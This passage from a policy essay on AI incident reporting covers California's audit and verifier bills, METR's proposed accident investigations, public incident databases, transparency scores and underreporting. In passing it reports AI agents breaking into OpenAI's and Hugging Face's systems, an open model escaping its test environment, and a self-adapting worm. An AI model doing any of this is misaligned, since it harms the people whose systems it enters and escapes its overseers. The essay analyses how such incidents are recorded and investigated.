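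The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. An earlier version would have required the state to keep certain reports while the auditor was on the register and for ten years afterward, but legislators dropped that as well. The state can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The public can complain about an auditor, but may struggle to spot a bad audit if they never see the report.

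SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations" that the state will designate as competent to assess the risks of AI models. According to CalMatters, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the responsible agency has until 2028 to take the main steps towards selecting and regulating these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Amendments on 24 August removed a planned state commission on AI standards and made clear that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those changes but still considered the framework premature.

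A voluntary scheme could work like Grossman's apples if customers became suspicious of developers without a certificate. But such a developer can argue that the assessment was too expensive, exposed too many secrets or used the wrong tests. And because the scheme concerns a model's risks, a developer might get a favourable assessment without showing the verifier its record of incidents.

| | METR inquiry at OpenAI | Illinois audit | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
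|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes, if it is large | No | No |
| Who chooses the outsider? | OpenAI invited METR | The developer | The developer, from a state register | The developer, from verifiers the state designates |
| Who pays? | METR, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| What may the outsider see? | Records OpenAI supplied on seven questions | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Apparently what the developer agrees to show | Apparently what the developer agrees to show |
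| What does the public see? | A report, after OpenAI's redactions | A summary and a redacted report | Apparently nothing, unless the developer publishes it | Apparently no full assessment, unless the developer publishes it |

### An accident investigator for AI

An annual audit checks whether a company followed its procedures, whereas an accident investigation tries to establish why something went wrong. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would try to trace an agent's behaviour to particular parts of its training and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder lists it, with what OpenAI provided.

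| What METR thinks investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the inquiry's scope |
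| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the inquiry's scope |

METR addressed its proposal to companies, so a developer could still decline it. Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry would prefer an investigator with the powers of the NTSB, which can demand evidence after a plane crash. The NTSB is publicly funded and decides for itself what to examine. It lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff, because they know the aircraft best, but it writes the findings itself and can publish them without needing the companies' consent.

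The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and its recommendations are not binding. Courts cannot admit its conclusions about an accident's cause in lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can use the underlying facts. Like the NTSB, a state attorney general can demand a company's records, as Alabama's did from OpenAI, but the attorney general's purpose is to establish whether the company broke the law.

Legislators creating an AI equivalent would have to decide which events it should investigate. If they required a death or great financial damage, the investigator would have had no role in the break-ins of 2026. It might be better to let it investigate selected near misses, as the NTSB can, so that a small staff could choose the cases it would learn the most from. The investigator would also need specialists who could earn far more at the companies they were investigating, and enough computing power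 to study incidents of this size without relying on the developer's models.

A public investigator would also have to act quickly. When METR's team arrived at OpenAI, the main model was already out of use and the message board had sat for days on systems that the agents had compromised. A public investigator could order a company to preserve the model and the logs as soon as it learned of an incident, and later insist on running the model under secure conditions. But someone would first have to tell the investigator about the incident.

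## Public incident databases and what they cannot see

Investigators can look for AI incidents in public databases without waiting for companies to report them. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They rely heavily on news coverage, so they mostly collect failures that somebody has already exposed.

### How a case enters a database

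| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds cases | Anyone may submit a source; editors review it | Software scans reputable news media | Submissions, including from the public |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Actual harm, with potential harm recorded separately as a hazard | A public event that causes or could cause harm |
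| How it classifies them | Several schemes side by side | The OECD's own categories | Its own categories |

The AI Incident Database has detailed public rules for its editors. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To test the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

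Some submissions to the AI Incident Database describe a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that these had piled up in the review queue by 2022. The editors now file them separately as "issues".

The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). About a year earlier, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) had put the number at just over 750 incidents. Adding the totals of the three databases would make little sense, because the same event can appear in all of them. Dixon and Frase also found that the databases' separate definitions and categories make their data hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues point out that even within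 the AI Incident Database, nobody has applied any one classification scheme to every case.

### One case, from article to record

Atherton and McGregor illustrate several of their rules with an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion contained legal errors generated by AI. Under the rules, an editor who receives a news article about it would proceed roughly as follows:

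1. Enter the article as a report, with its author, date, link and full text.
2. Search for the case name, the firm and similar terms. If the incident is already in the database, attach the article to it and stop.
3. Otherwise create an incident, dated to the day the firm filed the motion (apparently 9 April 2026) and not to the day the article came out.
4. Write a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters.
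5. Tag the firm as the organisation that used the AI, and the parties to the case as those harmed. Add broader tags such as "law firms", so that researchers can find similar cases.

A later article or a court sanction would go into the same record. The editor would not name the AI tool's developer unless a source did, since Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing the developer from a law firm's list of clients. If a colleague had caught the errors before the firm filed the motion, the case would normally not have qualified.

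The finished record fairly describes what happened in court. It is little help in judging the tool, because it does not show how many other lawyers used the same version or how often the tool invented a citation. If the tool ran on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to find out.

### What the method favours and misses

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports. They expect it to under-represent harm that affects marginalised groups, happens inside private organisations or looks like ordinary administration.

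California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so the state's records can be used to check the database's coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received as many as 22 collision reports a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents. The two monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not raise it much. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the database, since many of the collisions were probably minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, but it shows that the database's monthly count is a poor guide to the number of collisions.

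Internal failures are the most important gap in these databases for anyone trying to understand AI companies. The rules normally exclude errors that stay inside testing and attack demonstrations that harm nobody. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies as an incident, but it is doubtful whether the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server does, and no editor could have considered it before OpenAI disclosed it in August.

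The database accepts near misses, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the incident counts, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually does not. By the same logic, an agent that failed to break into a company because a password had changed might qualify, while one stopped by its own built-in safeguard probably would not. This rule is reasonable for a collection of harms, but it leaves out much of what other developers could learn from.

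Diffuse harm is also hard to record. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of people across millions of conversations. A study might show the pattern without identifying any patient who was harmed, so editors would file it as an issue rather than an incident.

If a company compensates a customer before any lawsuit, in exchange for confidentiality, there may be no public document for anyone to submit to an incident database.

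These gaps limit how much a database can change a company's decision to report. It hardly raises q, the chance of discovery, because most of its cases are already public. It may slightly increase L, the company's loss if it is found out, by keeping an embarrassing case easy to find after news coverage ends.

### Why the count goes up

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes documented AI incidents as increasing. That could be true for three quite different reasons, since:

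recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

If the number of incidents in a database doubles, AI may have become twice as dangerous to use, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists and editors may be catching twice the share of what goes wrong. Readers cannot separate these explanations using the count alone, and in practice all three probably change at once.

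Abraham and colleagues compared recorded incidents involving self-driving cars with test mileage. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of recorded incidents hardly changed while mileage grew, so incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant. Accounting for mileage changed how the incident counts could be interpreted, as it does for the crash reports that NHTSA collects.

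Deepfakes make up about a quarter of the database, but nobody publishes a measure of their use comparable to mileage for vehicles. The researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub as a rough substitute, and Google searches to measure public attention. After these adjustments, the lasting rise in risk began in March 2022, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. I would not rely on the exact month, because a tool's popularity among programmers is weak evidence of how many people use it for fraud.

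Press attention to a topic can also lead to more press attention. In early 2026 the database's own blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale", attributing it to a study. Reporting delays also tend to make the most recent months look safer than they were. Reports on self-driving incidents came an average of 170 days after the event.

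Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should judge the trend by reading the reports, because no formula can derive it from the counts. When they read the self-driving cases, they could identify Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and exit. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because they already knew the history.

### What monitors would need from companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 AI companies on how much they make public. It found that none of them published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Usage is one of four kinds of information that would make incident records much easier to interpret.

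| Information | What it would help outsiders work out | What they have now |
|---|---|---|
| Usage figures | Whether incidents are growing faster than use | No detailed totals from any company in the index |
| The model version involved | Whether an update caused or cured the fault | Six of the 13 companies disclosed no protocol for versions |
| A stable identifier for each incident | Whether two reports describe the same event | Separate numbering in separate databases |
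| Records linking an agent to its operator | Whom to warn, and who holds the logs | Usually nothing they can consult |

Model versions matter in incident reports because a product can keep its name for years while the model behind it changes. Without the version, readers can't tell whether ten reports about one chatbot describe a single fault that the developer has fixed or ten separate faults that remain.

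A shared identifier would probably be the easiest of the four to provide. Cybersecurity already has one for software flaws. The CVE programme, which partly inspired the AI Incident Database, gives each flaw a single number that everybody can cite. If the developer, the victim and every agency used one number for an AI incident, analysts could combine their accounts without counting the event more than once. The number itself would contain no confidential information.

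Linking agents to operators is harder. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, attacks by agents will become more difficult to detect and trace as more capable models become publicly downloadable. An agent could carry a visible label, but an agent trying to hide might remove it. It would be safer for developers and cloud providers to keep their own records of who ran which agent, when and from which network addresses, and to answer when a victim asks. Those records would not need to be public, and many operators would have good privacy reasons to object if they were.

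### What companies disclose now

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall probably reflects stricter marking, since 55 of the 100 questions were new. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

Companies scored 25% on average for usage data. Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million conversations, which shows what people use its model for but not how much they use it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, explained that they lack some usage information because their customers hold it.

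The index also includes seven questions about monitoring after release, including whether a company discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse. The average score was 43%. OpenAI scored five out of seven, Anthropic four, Google three and Meta two, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney scored zero. The questions also cover bug bounties and feedback forms, and the scores date from 2025, before California's reporting law took effect. The scores measure whether a company publishes something on a subject, so a company could score well while leaving out its worst failure.

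The three highest scorers on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, large customers could also press for incident reports. But Amazon, which the index also classes as a business supplier, scored only 39, so business customers evidently do not always get the information they might want.

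### How much goes missing

Nobody has measured underreporting across all AI incidents. Two figures from narrower or older fields give some idea of the problem, but neither can be applied directly to AI incidents as a whole.

In the study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. People could report only the misses they noticed, so the monitors' true miss rate is probably higher. Suppose people notice half of what the monitors miss. Then for every 100 known incidents, another 38 go unnoticed, and the monitors catch only about 45% of the total. The study covered production incidents in cloud services, and a service that stops working is much easier to notice than a model that quietly deceives its user. The study also does not measure how many incidents a company knew about and kept to itself.

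The other figure comes from medicine, where Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 12 countries and found a median underreporting rate of 94%. For studies of particular serious side effects, the median was still 85%. Most of this reporting was voluntary and was expected largely of doctors, who had been trained to recognise side effects and mostly had no product to protect.

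The drug studies do not justify multiplying the 1,200 recorded AI incidents by about 17 to estimate a real total of roughly 20,000. The middle half of those studies found that between 82% and 98% of cases went unreported, which alone would put the multiplier anywhere between about 6 and 50. No single rate could fit both fatal robotaxi crashes, which almost always reach the news, and bad answers in private chats, which almost never do. The medical evidence does support the more modest conclusion that a voluntary system can miss most of what happens even when the people reporting have little to hide.

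### Reports from users and researchers

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. American medical device rules already require manufacturers to report certain failures and allow patients and doctors to do so. The researchers also recommend using existing reporting channels where possible. For example, an AI failure in a medical device would be reported to the drug and device regulator rather than a new AI office.

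New York will have to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Each report must explain why the incident qualifies. A user who has seen only one conversation could rarely explain why it involved a catastrophic risk or a loss of control, so the channel may be more useful to employees and specialists.

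Independent researchers can find faults that ordinary users would not, but testing a model often means trying to make it misbehave. Its terms of service may forbid this, and a researcher could lose access or be sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The Transparency Index now covers whether each company publishes its policy on legal action against such researchers.

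Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing. Because it is about security flaws, it also offers less reassurance to someone testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

This kind of protection needs limits, because a developer can waive only its own claims. It cannot permit a researcher's agents to probe someone else's website, as Trajectory Labs' agents did to Epoch AI's. Within those limits, protection would raise the chance of finding faults that anyone can reproduce in a released model. It would not help uncover failures in a company's own tests, which outsiders can study only if the company or a court gives them access.

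### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs, so the assumption so far, that some company could see a failure if it looked, may not hold. In an open letter defending such models, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

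In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo about New York's law that they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell. They were more worried by a June experiment than by OpenAI's break-in. In that experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though without entering anyone else's systems, according to Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

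In their memo, Matias and Zhang make two main criticisms of the law's scope. First, they argue that computing power is a poor test of which systems need monitoring, because a small model with tools and autonomy may be more dangerous than a large one without them. They would consider autonomy, tools and the setting in which an agent works. Second, they want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, since the business running an open model may be the only one to see it fail. Under current state laws, a company that only deploys another company's model has no duty to report.

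Extending the duty would help much more with careless businesses than with criminals, who would not report themselves. The best evidence of criminal use will probably come from victims and from the companies whose services attackers use. Abraham and colleagues found some support for this in their deepfake data. Estimated risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but they found no such fall after later national and international measures. Much else changed over those years, so the comparison is only suggestive.

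A wider reporting duty would also cover thousands of small companies with little legal help. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose making reports cheaper to file. But a report from one of thousands of businesses running the same open model could stay anonymous, much as a pilot's report does, whereas a frontier developer's could not.
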